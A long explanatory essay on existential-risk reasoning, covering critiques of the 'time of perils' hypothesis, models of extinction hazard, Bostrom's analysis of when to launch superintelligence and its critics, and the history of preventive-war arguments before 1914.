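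The astronomer Carl Sagan, who popularised the idea of a time of perils, hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power. Ord similarly hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a fall in risk of several hundred times or more. Unity would encourage governments to care about the whole world instead of their own citizens, for example, but India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's population. Uniting the world would therefore make extinction less than seven times as important to their governments as it is now. (A sevenfold increase in concern could still reduce the risk by more or less than seven times.)

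Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the natural risk this century at one in 10,000, a tiny part of his one-in-six estimate of the total risk. Thorstad thinks people who could engineer a pandemic to kill everyone on Earth could probably get it to Mars too. The distances between stars might give later settlers years of warning, but that protection is probably many millennia away.

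He leaves out the possibility that artificial intelligence will end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. This is a large gap, because many people who expect the danger to pass expect artificial intelligence to end it. Even if his case against the other arguments succeeds, it may not show that the time of perils hypothesis is improbable.

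History also weakens the case a little. The natural risk of extinction has been so low that humanity could expect to survive for hundreds of thousands of years. Anyone who thinks the risk is now 20% a century believes it has risen at least a thousandfold. A fall of the same size would be surprising, but on their view the risk has already changed that much once.

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable, because even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. Thorstad quotes the argument in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism. The arithmetic supports this argument. If there is a 1% chance that humanity faces two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%, that chance alone makes cutting this century's risk by a tenth worth 1.6*v*, sixteen times what the cut would be worth if the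 risk never fell.

Thorstad thinks that a strong and implausible claim needs a good argument before it deserves even a 1% probability, and this is the main disagreement between the two sides. At a probability of one in 100,000, the same scenario adds only 0.0016*v*, which is small enough to ignore. Uncertainty about how high the risk is doesn't add value by itself, since cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1*v* at any constant level. The extra value comes from the possibility that the risk will fall. A probability as low as one in 100,000 seems overconfident for a question about technology over the next few centuries, and I expect most people who study the evidence would settle on something higher.

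Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum for replies. The economist Philip Trammell answered that earlier work had already refuted every important argument in Thorstad's papers on the subject. In his detailed example, he pointed to an estimate that money spent on watching for asteroids does more than twice as much long-term good as the same amount given to the best global health charity does in the short term, even if the future has a fairly low value. The example concerned a different paper, so it doesn't settle the dispute about the time of perils, but it does suggest that prevention can be cost-effective without astronomical stakes.

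Muñoz Morán's results depend heavily on the assumptions. The table gives the value of reducing the risk by one ten-thousandth of its level for five years, measured in years of the present world. In the last column, value grows very quickly and then levels off.

| Risk over time | Constant value | Square of time | Fast growth, then a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 180 |
| One dangerous period | 0.0089 | 182 | 8,620 |
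| Two dangerous periods | 0.0073 | 147 | 6,990 |
| Gradual fall to a low level | 0.0005 | 0.033 | 203 |

A second dangerous period removes only about a fifth of the value. How fast value grows matters far more, and if it grows quickly, the precaution is worth 180 years even at a constant risk. These figures depend on guesses about how good the future could become, so they are better evidence of how uncertain the answer is than of any particular answer.

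### Surviving forever and lasting longer

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give an economic argument that the danger will pass. As people get richer, they care less about extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so a richer society is willing to give up more consumption for safety. In their model, new technology always makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same, but the best policy can eventually reduce the danger faster than technology increases it. The risk rises at first and then falls towards zero.

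Thorstad had criticised Aschenbrenner's earlier paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, for treating consumption as the source of the danger, when pessimists mostly blame technology. The newer model avoids that objection but is still open to another, which Carl Shulman raised against the earlier paper, that real governments don't make one collective decision in the interest of the whole world. Each country would suffer only part of the harm from extinction and would prefer others to pay for preventing it. The model shows that a time of perils could follow from sensible policy, but gives much less reason to expect governments to adopt such policy.

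Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a precise condition for long-run survival. Let *X* be the hazard rate added up over all future time. The chance that humanity never suffers a catastrophe of its own making is

e^(−*X*).

Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 95% if *X* is 0.05, about 37% if *X* is 1, and zero if *X* is infinite. Any constant hazard above zero makes *X* infinite, so humanity can survive indefinitely only if the hazard falls towards zero quickly enough to keep *X* finite.

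A temporary precaution can permanently improve humanity's prospects if *X* is finite. For example, reducing *X* from 1 to 0.9 raises the chance of surviving forever from 37% to 41%. If *X* is infinite, subtracting a finite amount leaves it infinite, so a temporary precaution can't change that chance.

Even if extinction is certain eventually, reducing the risk now can still prolong humanity's survival. At a constant extinction risk of 0.2% a year, humanity survives for 500 years on average. Halving that risk for the next century raises the average to about 548 years. The chance of surviving forever is zero in both cases, so looking only at that chance would miss the benefit.

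Even if *X* is infinite, extinction may be unlikely to come soon. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. These risks add up without limit, so extinction is certain, but humanity has about an 81% chance of lasting a billion years.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same reasoning to study the speed of technological progress. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, moving faster through the dangerous levels reduces *X* when *X* is finite. When *X* is infinite, a temporary acceleration does not change the chance of surviving forever. Stopping progress leaves the hazard at its present level and makes extinction certain. Returning the world to its 1924 condition might lower the risk for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

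These results depend on safety improving along with the rest of technology. If safety improves independently of other technology, faster progress elsewhere can turn a finite *X* into an infinite one. In slides presented in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argued that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow down, since faster progress may bring dangerous technology sooner. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

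### Petrov and the next nuclear war

In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. He was right, and he may have prevented a nuclear war, though his superiors might also have doubted the warning. In an online debate about whether anyone can affect the world for more than a few centuries, one participant gave Petrov as an example of someone who could. The participant also considered a possible reply: if another such war is bound to happen within a few centuries, the effect of preventing the first one soon disappears. (The participant thought this had something going for it, but that a few centuries seemed too short.)

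Suppose that the war would have ended humanity, and that humanity has faced a constant extinction risk of 0.5% a year since then. Humanity would have about a 22% chance of surviving for 300 years after Petrov's decision, and less than a 1% chance of surviving for 1,000, so the reply is right that his influence on the distant future would be small. But his decision would have given humanity an average of 200 more years. More than forty of those years have already passed, and billions of people have been born in that time.

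The reply also depends on "bound to happen" being almost literally true. If there is a 95% chance that another war destroys humanity after two centuries, and a 5% chance that humanity becomes safe and lasts for 10,000 centuries, preventing the first war gains an average of about 502 centuries, nearly all of them from the 5% chance.

The reply that the harm will happen eventually anyway is even weaker for a nuclear war that leaves survivors, because such a war could happen more than once. The Second World War did not make the First any less terrible, and preventing the First would not have been pointless just because the Second was coming.

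### The end of the universe

Even if people eliminated every danger of their own making, the Earth would eventually become uninhabitable, and the universe may one day be unable to support life anywhere. But certain extinction in the distant future reduces the value of cutting risk now far less than a persistent risk does. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction this century, then no risk until it dies out in a billion years. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 200,000*v*, compared with 0.1*v* if the risk stays at 20% every century, even though extinction is certain in both cases.

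Some people think an eventual end makes all effort pointless, however distant that end is. The philosopher William Lane Craig writes that because humanity will cease to exist, it makes no ultimate difference whether it ever existed. Tolstoy, during a crisis in later life, asked why he should do anything if people would sooner or later forget his deeds. Bertrand Russell expected human achievement to perish with the solar system, but didn't conclude that life was pointless.

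In *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, Trisel (2004) imagines a girl who has fallen down a well and is in terrible pain. Her father learns that humanity will die out in two weeks, and tells the people around him that there is no point in helping her. They would rightly be disgusted. Helping her is worthwhile because it ends her pain, even if humanity dies out two weeks later.

Trisel thinks that people like Tolstoy raise their standards without noticing. When Tolstoy was younger, he judged his efforts by whether he was making progress. Later he also required that people remember his works forever, a standard he was certain to fail. Nobody is distressed that they can't jump to the moon, and Trisel thinks people should accept the limits on their influence in the same way. He adds that achievements are events, which can't be undone. A book will eventually crumble, but it will always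 be true that someone wrote it and that others enjoyed it.

Some efforts do depend on humanity lasting long enough. If a vaccine will take fifty years to develop and humanity dies out in twenty, the work will protect no one. But this is a reason to want extinction to come later, so it counts against the inevitability argument.

Trisel goes further and concludes that it needn't matter to people whether humanity lasts for a long time. He imagines future people who use our medicines but destroy our art and deny that we ever existed. He suspects that we wouldn't care how long such people survived, which would suggest that our interest in future generations is mostly a wish for their appreciation. This seems doubtful, because many people would resent such ungrateful descendants and still not want them to die. Even on Trisel's view, extinction in the next few months would be an enormous loss for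 the eight billion people alive today, because it would cut their lives short.

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, quoted in *The Paradox of Doom*, covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Taken literally, this includes the death of the last intelligent beings in a dying universe, which may be impossible to prevent. His 2013 definition refers instead to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life".

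Because of the word "premature", the definition depends on how much longer life could have lasted. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural risk of human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year. At that rate, humanity could expect to survive natural dangers for at least another 870,000 years, so extinction this century would be very premature. If people's own technology will always be dangerous, they can expect much less time, just as Joe's disease left him only two months. They would still lose that time if they went extinct this century.

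In an abstract reproduced by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton asks, "Why postpone human extinction?" He describes the dominant answer as the utilitarian view that postponing extinction matters if it leads to the greatest total happiness. Critics object that people have reason to make others happy but no reason to create happy people, and that a terrible future could contain more total happiness than a wonderful one if it had enough people in it. Neither the utilitarian view nor these objections require the future to be endless.

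## Risks that must be taken once to reach safety

People can sometimes escape a lasting danger only by going through a brief one. Suppose a climber is stuck on a ledge under loose rock, and the only way off is across a snow bridge that might collapse. The longer the climber stays on the ledge, the more likely a rock is to hit them, but the snow bridge is dangerous only while they cross it.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called a danger like the falling rock a state risk, because it accumulates for as long as someone stays in a given condition. He called a danger like the snow bridge a step risk (Ord calls it a transition risk), because it comes from moving from one condition to another. *State vs. step risk*, in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives asteroids as an example of a state risk. Unless people learn to deflect them, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030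 than by 2029. The entry's clearest example of a step risk is the creation of advanced AI.

Unlike a state risk, which gives people a reason to leave their present condition soon, a step risk gives them no general reason to hurry or to wait. The climber should consider waiting if the snow will freeze harder after dark, and should go now if it is melting.

For a step risk, "unavoidable" therefore describes only the exposure. The climber has to cross the bridge, but the chance of harm depends on when and how they cross. If the bridge has a 20% chance of collapsing at noon and a 5% chance after dark, waiting until dark removes three-quarters of the danger from a crossing that has to happen anyway. Having to cross eventually is no reason to cross at noon, though the danger of falling rock while waiting might be.

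### How long to wait

Let *h* be the hazard rate while waiting, and let *s*(*t*) be the chance that the crossing succeeds if it happens at time *t*. At a constant hazard rate, the chance of surviving until *t* is e^(−*ht*), so the chance of reaching safety is

e^(−*ht*) × *s*(*t*).

This is highest when *s*′(*t*)/*s*(*t*) = *h*. People should therefore wait as long as the yearly proportional growth in the chance of success exceeds the yearly chance of disaster. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) attributes this rule to a minimalist model by Binder (2021). For example, if another year of preparation would raise the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%, waiting is worthwhile if the yearly chance of disaster is below about 2.5%.

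Now suppose the step risk starts at 20% and falls each year by a tenth of its current level. The best time to cross is when it has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*), where *r* = −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.

| Background hazard per year | Best wait | Step risk at the crossing | Chance of reaching safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% | 96% |
| 1% | 8 years | 8.7% | 84% |
| 3% | none | 20% | 80% |

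In every row, crossing immediately gives an 80% chance of reaching safety, while never crossing makes disaster certain. That certainty is a reason to cross at some point, but it doesn't determine when. The best wait ranges from nothing to 29 years, depending on the yearly hazard and the speed of preparation.

The rule gives value only to reaching safety and none to the time people live before crossing, which can lead to strange results. Suppose the crossing has a 99% chance of killing everyone and will never get safer, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. Under the rule, people should cross at once, for a 1% chance of success. But if they stayed where they are, they would survive another 1,000 years on average, so the gamble makes sense only if life after a successful crossing is worth more than 100,000 years of life before it.

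### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom applies this kind of reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at practically everything. He wrote partly in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a superintelligence that shared human aims would cure diseases and reverse ageing.

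Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better comparison than the Russian roulette some writers use. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation is much more dangerous than any single day without it, but if it succeeds, the patient gains years of better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

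His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. After a successful launch, everyone's risk of dying would stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If launching has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

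(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true when *x* is below about 97%. At exactly 97%, the average is 42 years, made up of a 3% chance of 1,400 years and a 97% chance of none. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

So much danger seems acceptable because ordinary death would otherwise leave people only 40 more years. If they could already expect 700, the same calculation would allow a risk of up to 50%, and if they could expect 1,400, it would allow none. The certainty of death doesn't affect the result, because people would still be certain to die after a successful launch, only much later. Like the deprivation account of death, the calculation measures how much life each future contains. It avoids the basic mistake of the inevitability argument because it gives the remaining 40 years their full value, which a small chance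 of 1,400 years still outweighs.

The 97% figure depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3%, an average of 40 more years is worth about 18 years now, and an average of 1,400 more years is worth about 33. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life before it, the highest acceptable risk would be 72%.

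### The best delay in Bostrom's model

Few people face a choice between launching today and never launching, so most of the paper concerns timing. Waiting lets researchers make the system safer, but people die of other causes in the meantime. The table shows how long it is best to wait if research reduces the risk by a tenth of its current level each year.

| Risk if launched today | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3%, and life afterwards twice as good |
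|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that people would gain, while a death next year still counts almost fully. A better life after the launch shortens the wait, because each year of delay means one less year of that life. If the improvement is large enough, discounting favours launching sooner, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

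The best wait is longest when safety research is neither very slow nor very fast. With an initial risk of 50% and no discounting, it is zero if research reduces the risk by 1% a year, 9.4 years at 10% a year, 3.9 years at 50% and 1.7 years at 90%. If research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. A short wait is enough if research is very fast, because most of the risk is soon gone.

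Most people wouldn't bet their remaining life on a coin flip to double it, and Bostrom also allows for this caution. Using an estimate of it from health economics and the assumptions in the last column, he gets a wait of 1.1 years for an initial risk of 20% and 8.4 years for 50%. In the 50% case, the launch would still have about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

These waits are short partly because people die much faster in the model than in reality. Bostrom uses a constant hazard rate of 2.5% a year to give people an average of 40 more years, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. The actual figure is about 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8% of the population. Most people die old, so a population with an average of 40 years left loses relatively few people in the first decade.

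The death rate matters because the main harm from waiting is the deaths that happen meanwhile. If the death rate is 0.9% a year, which allows a little for today's population getting older, the best wait for a 20% initial risk without discounting is about ten years instead of eight months. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, it is about two years instead of none. More realistic death rates therefore weaken the case for an immediate launch, even for someone who accepts the rest of the model.

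### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom's practical advice comes from a more detailed model, in which safety research speeds up once a system capable of superintelligence exists. Before then, researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards they can study the real system and use it to help with the research, though he expects the easy gains to run out.

In one of his scenarios, the capability is five years away, and research reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the rate rises to 70% a year for about four months, then falls to 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. Five years of work before the system exists would lower an initial risk of 20% to about 15.5%. The first 16 months of work on the real system would lower the same initial risk to about 10.5%.

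Bostrom summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": if people in this scenario could reach the capability immediately, their best plan would be to do so, pause for 16 months, and then launch, 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would.

He gives reasons to expect a burst of progress after the capability arrives, but the rates are assumptions. If research on weaker systems is nearly as useful, people gain much less safety by hurrying to the capability. The plan also requires whoever has the finished system to stop and examine it when they would be most tempted to use it.

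People who pause can also test the system, so fixing a launch date in advance is a poor plan. Bostrom considers tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so dangerous systems tend to fail repeatedly. In the scenario above, launching only when the results are good enough reduces the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3% and adds almost two years to the average wait. In a scenario where the capability already exists and safety research later speeds up, testing shortens the average wait by two years, because people don't have to keep delaying systems that pass. Bostrom stresses that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

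He is less optimistic about pauses in practice and lists more than a dozen ways they could go wrong. People might pause too early, see no benefit and refuse to pause again when it matters. Work might move to secretive military projects. Faster computers might accumulate during the pause, making progress sudden and more dangerous when it resumes. The model assumes that somebody controls the launch date, so it doesn't address the common claim that someone else will build superintelligence anyway.

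A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps thinking "not yet". Like the inevitability argument, the swimmer's reasoning applies equally well every day, but it always favours delay. People who pause would do better to decide in advance what would end the pause.

### Whether only existing people count

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. On this view, human extinction is bad because eight billion people would each lose about 40 years of life, and the loss of all later generations does not make it worse.

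The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this surprising from Bostrom, whose earlier work emphasised the vast number of people who could live in the future. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone makes a bold claim (here, that humanity should hurry) and retreats to a modest one when challenged (that humanity should hurry if only existing people matter).

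Bostrom answered a similar complaint from Jan Kulveit in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting perspective is correct, but that it might be part of a more plausible view and so was worth working out separately. He also agreed that people may well quote the paper in the way Kulveit feared. The paper states its restriction in its title and abstract, but it presents the comparison with surgery as the right one without repeating that restriction, so Häggström's worry seems reasonable.

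Another participant in the discussion pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a small chance of immortality. At a 20% risk of extinction each time, humanity would probably not have survived ten such gambles. Earlier generations had no technology that could plausibly have extended their lives by centuries, so none of them faced quite this choice. But the example shows that each gamble in a series can look good to the people alive at the time, even though the whole series makes extinction almost certain.

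Defenders of the perspective replied that most people do care mainly about themselves and those close to them. One defender cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the simplest way, didn't find human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones.

But the model's results change considerably if people care mostly, rather than only, about those now living. One reader reran it for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, without discounting, the wait before launch grew from eight months to 11 years. The longer wait would lower the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%, and remaining life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,008. Launching immediately was no longer the best choice in any of the cases where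 it had been before.

This sacrifice is bigger than it sounds, since 112 years is almost three times what the average person has left to live today. Still, people need only partial concern for the future to accept it, while Bostrom's short waits depend on their having almost none.

### Consent and fairness

A heart patient decides about their own operation, but whoever launches superintelligence would decide for everyone at once, and people have very different reasons to hurry. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, with no discounting, Bostrom's formula implies that someone expected to live ten more years should want to wait about four months, while someone expected to live 60 more years should want to wait almost 13 years.

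Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait. An opposing view is that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, and that the priority should be to let the young get that far. This would favour a much longer wait. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly when people are ill and lonely. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

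Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom considers people's well-being but not their consent. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, and people do accept some risk for much smaller benefits. But he has good reason to want people asked, and he thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

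Bostrom told Kulveit that calculating the consequences of a choice doesn't settle who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds and leave the decision to the patient. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the people affected still haven't consented, and no launch date could suit both someone with ten years left to live and someone with 60.

Average life expectancy also doesn't show how gains and losses would be shared. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A critic observed that the simplest calculation therefore gives the same score to a plan with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second plan monstrous, though it does leave survivors who could have children.

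Bostrom replied that the 97% threshold concerns only whether life expectancy rises, not how much risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the expected results were the same. That seems right, but it also means a launch can be wrong even if it raises life expectancy.

Some forum participants objected that a failed launch could be worse than death, for example if the people who controlled a superintelligence kept everyone else in permanent servitude. Others replied that there would be no economic reason for servitude once machines did all the work better, though cruelty or a wish to dominate might still motivate it. The model leaves out such outcomes. If a failed launch meant 1,400 years of a life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the highest acceptable chance of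 failure would be about 49% instead of 97%, because each failure would cancel out a success.

### Other ways to live longer

The surgery comparison also assumes that the patient has no other treatment. Several replies to the paper suggested alternatives, including ordinary medical research on ageing, ways of making people more intelligent, and cryonics (preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them). One reply criticised Bostrom for examining what would happen if death rates fell without superintelligence but never estimating how likely such a fall is.

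A modest chance of extending life by other means hardly changes the simplest calculation. If medical research had a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 more years without superintelligence, their average remaining lifespan without it would rise from 40 years to 176, and the highest acceptable risk from launching it would fall from 97% to about 87%. The prospect of medical progress matters more to the timing of the launch. In Bostrom's example, if people became confident that the rate of ageing would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, because most people alive now could expect to be alive then.

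Discounting limits how long people would wait even if death rates fell. In the scenario where the capability already exists and the initial risk is 50%, Bostrom calculates that the best pause is 1.3 years at present death rates. If death rates fell to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause would be 6.3 years at a 3% discount rate and about 15 years at 1.5%.

In the discussion, Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile. He thought there was a decent chance that existing preservation methods already work, but hardly anyone uses them. He described progress against ageing as slow, and hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. People who want to delay superintelligence therefore have a reason to fund such research, since it would make waiting less harmful whether or not they got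 their delay.

### When future generations count

Bostrom had emphasised the opposite conclusion in 2003, arguing that even very long delays in developing technology can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction and future generations count as much as the present one. Suppose that a safe and equally good future could last until a fixed date a billion years from now. A delay of a million years would use up 0.1% of that time. If humanity were sure to survive a delay that long, raising the chance of reaching that future by just over 0.1% of its current level would be enough to justify the delay.

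Humanity can't be sure of surviving the delay, so the background hazard matters again. The relevant hazard for humanity is extinction, because one person's death doesn't end the attempt. Ord estimates the risk from natural dangers alone at one in 10,000 a century, or about one in a million a year. If the step risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the earlier rule gives a wait of about 94 years. If it falls by only 0.1% of its value each year, the wait is about 5,300 years. With the same 20% risk and slow progress, Bostrom's 2026 model without discounting gives an immediate launch.

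The two answers assume the same technology but differ in whether future generations count equally. In the 2026 model, each death during the wait counts as the loss of nearly all the centuries that person might have had. If future generations count equally, other people can have those centuries instead. This is still hard on the people who die during the wait, and at today's rate more than 300 billion would die of ordinary causes over 5,300 years.

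The disagreement shrinks if humanity is in serious danger from other sources. Suppose the background extinction risk is 1% a year, and the risk of taking the step starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Someone who cares only about humanity reaching safety should then wait about eight years. Someone who cares only about people alive today should wait about ten years, assuming realistic death rates and no discounting.

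## Acting early because it will happen anyway: war, nuclear weapons and AI

In Bostrom's model, somebody controls when superintelligence arrives. People who expect a rival to act first often reason that a dangerous event is coming anyway, so they should cause it themselves, at a time or in a way that suits them. This goes further than the inevitability argument, whose conclusion is only that avoiding the event gains little. Generals have recommended war on these grounds, and founders of AI companies have used similar reasoning to justify building technology they consider dangerous.

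### The case for preventive war

In December 1912 Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany met his military chiefs to discuss a possible European war. According to The Local (2014), Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, told him "I consider a war inevitable", and added that the sooner it came, the better. Müller, an admiral at the meeting, wrote in his diary that Moltke's reason was Germany's shortage of money, which meant that its opponents could arm faster and the army's position would keep getting worse. Admiral Tirpitz wanted to postpone the war by eighteen months, but Moltke replied that the navy wouldn't be ready then either.

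The argument for fighting early runs:

1. War will come sooner or later.
2. Our position is getting worse, so a later war will cost us more.
3. Fighting now will spare us the later war.
4. Therefore we should fight now.

By the earlier formula, if a country doesn't discount later harm, a war now is the better choice only when *c·Q·H*₂ is greater than *H*₁. If the later war would be 50% worse than a war now, and fighting now would rule it out completely, fighting now makes sense only when the chance of the later war is above 67%. That threshold rises to 89% if fighting now would cancel only three-quarters of the later harm. If the later war would be only 20% worse, a war now that cancels three-quarters of its harm is a mistake even when the later war is certain (0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9). These calculations leave out the years of peace before the later war, which are a further reason to wait.

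Moltke didn't act on his own reasoning at the time. Müller complained in his diary that Moltke failed to draw the obvious conclusion, which was to send Russia or France an ultimatum. In the German text (*Der Kriegsrat Dezember 1912*), Müller wrote that this would have started the war with Germany in the right. He added that the meeting had almost no results.

Historians disagree about how much Moltke's belief mattered afterwards. An editor of one of his memoranda thought the memorandum cleared him of wanting a preventive war, because it dealt only with long-term rearmament. Fritz Fischer, in a passage that Wiser Today (2007) reproduces, replied that Moltke's many remarks about inevitable war show that he must have wanted to fight before 1917, when Germany's opponents would be too strong to beat. Moltke could have planned for a long arms race while hoping for an early war, so the memorandum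 doesn't settle the question.

### July 1914

By 1914 Moltke was recommending war more directly. According to *The First World War*, a history of the Habsburg monarchy's last years, he urged Gottlieb von Jagow, who ran the foreign ministry, to seize any opportunity for a pre-emptive war if Germany wanted a chance of winning. The book describes soldiers and some politicians all over Europe who thought war was unavoidable and better today than tomorrow.

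These beliefs made leaders think they had little to lose by taking provocative steps. On 30 July, after Austria-Hungary had attacked Serbia, the Russian foreign minister Sergei Sazonov told the Tsar that war had become unavoidable. He argued that Russia should therefore prepare for it fully, without worrying that the preparations might cause it. The Tsar ordered general mobilisation. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready, so German generals felt they couldn't wait, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August.

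If war was certain by then, Sazonov was right that mobilising couldn't make it more likely. But suppose the chance was 70% and mobilising raised it to 95%. Treating war as certain would then have meant ignoring a 25-point increase in the chance of a world war. This error is most serious when the outcome is still open, because only then can a decision change it.

Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor in 1914, admitted in a private conversation in 1918 that the First World War had in a certain sense been a preventive war. He said the generals had told him Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later.

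The historian Wolfgang Mommsen argued in 1981 that widespread talk in Germany of an inevitable war helped to bring it about, as in the self-fulfilling predictions described earlier. Holger Afflerbach later argued that many Europeans thought a great war improbable, and that this made their leaders more willing to take risks because they expected the other side to back down. Different people could have held these two beliefs, or the same person in different weeks, so it would be too simple to say that Europe went to war because everyone thought it had to.

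The premise that Germany's position was getting worse was partly true, since Russia was expanding its army and railways. But delay can't weaken both sides relative to each other, and the side it strengthens has a reason to wait. When generals on both sides think war is better today than tomorrow, at least some of them have probably misjudged the balance of power.

The premise that fighting now would replace a later war was the most mistaken. About two million German soldiers died, Germany lost, and it was fighting another world war within 25 years.

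### Bismarck on waiting

Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor who unified Germany, supposedly said that preventive war is like committing suicide out of fear of death. The historian Margaret MacMillan credits him with the saying in a passage quoted on Goodreads' *The War That Ended Peace Quotes*.

Bismarck's speeches are less consistent than the saying suggests. In 1871 he told the German parliament that "if a war really cannot be avoided", a government has a duty to fight it when the losses and risk will be lowest. James Stone, who quotes the speech in *The War Scare of 1875*, notes that contemporaries couldn't tell whether Bismarck meant it or was trying to frighten other governments. The statement is also conditional, and Bismarck gave no test for deciding when a war really can't be avoided.

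In January 1887 Bismarck was convinced that France and Germany would fight sooner or later, according to *The European Situation*, a report published at the time in the Otago Witness newspaper. He had a reason to sound alarmed, because he wanted parliament to pass an army bill. A year later he told parliament that Germany was strong enough to defend itself even if someone attacked it at a less favourable moment. It could therefore wait and let providence decide whether a war might "become unnecessary after all", in the translation published by GHDI, an archive of German historical documents. He therefore wanted Germany to arm, saying in *Speech to Reichstag on Diplomacy* that it must be as strong as it possibly could be.

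The prediction of 1887 came true more than 27 years later, when France and Germany went to war again in August 1914. A German government that had attacked in 1887 because war was coming "sooner or later" would have given up those years of peace. Attacking then might not have prevented the war of 1914 either, because the French had wanted revenge ever since they lost the previous war.

The comparison with suicide is only partly fair to people who favour preventive war, because a country can win a war and they usually claim that a later war would be worse. In another way the comparison is too generous to them, because a particular war is almost never as certain as death. It works best against someone who thinks a later war would be no worse than one now, since that person would be accepting the harm early for no gain.

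### When the reasoning is sound

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon worked out when a declining country could be right to attack. Earlier writers had often treated the decline itself as reason enough. Fearon pointed out that war harms both sides, so there should usually be some agreement that both would prefer to fighting, and he asked why they fail to reach it.

Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 points to each. If they fight now, the declining country has a 60% chance of winning everything. Once its rival has grown, that chance will be only 30%. Each side loses 10 points in a war, whoever wins. Fighting now is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the declining country and 40 − 10 = 30 to the rival. Both would do better by dividing the territory 60–40 and keeping to that split.

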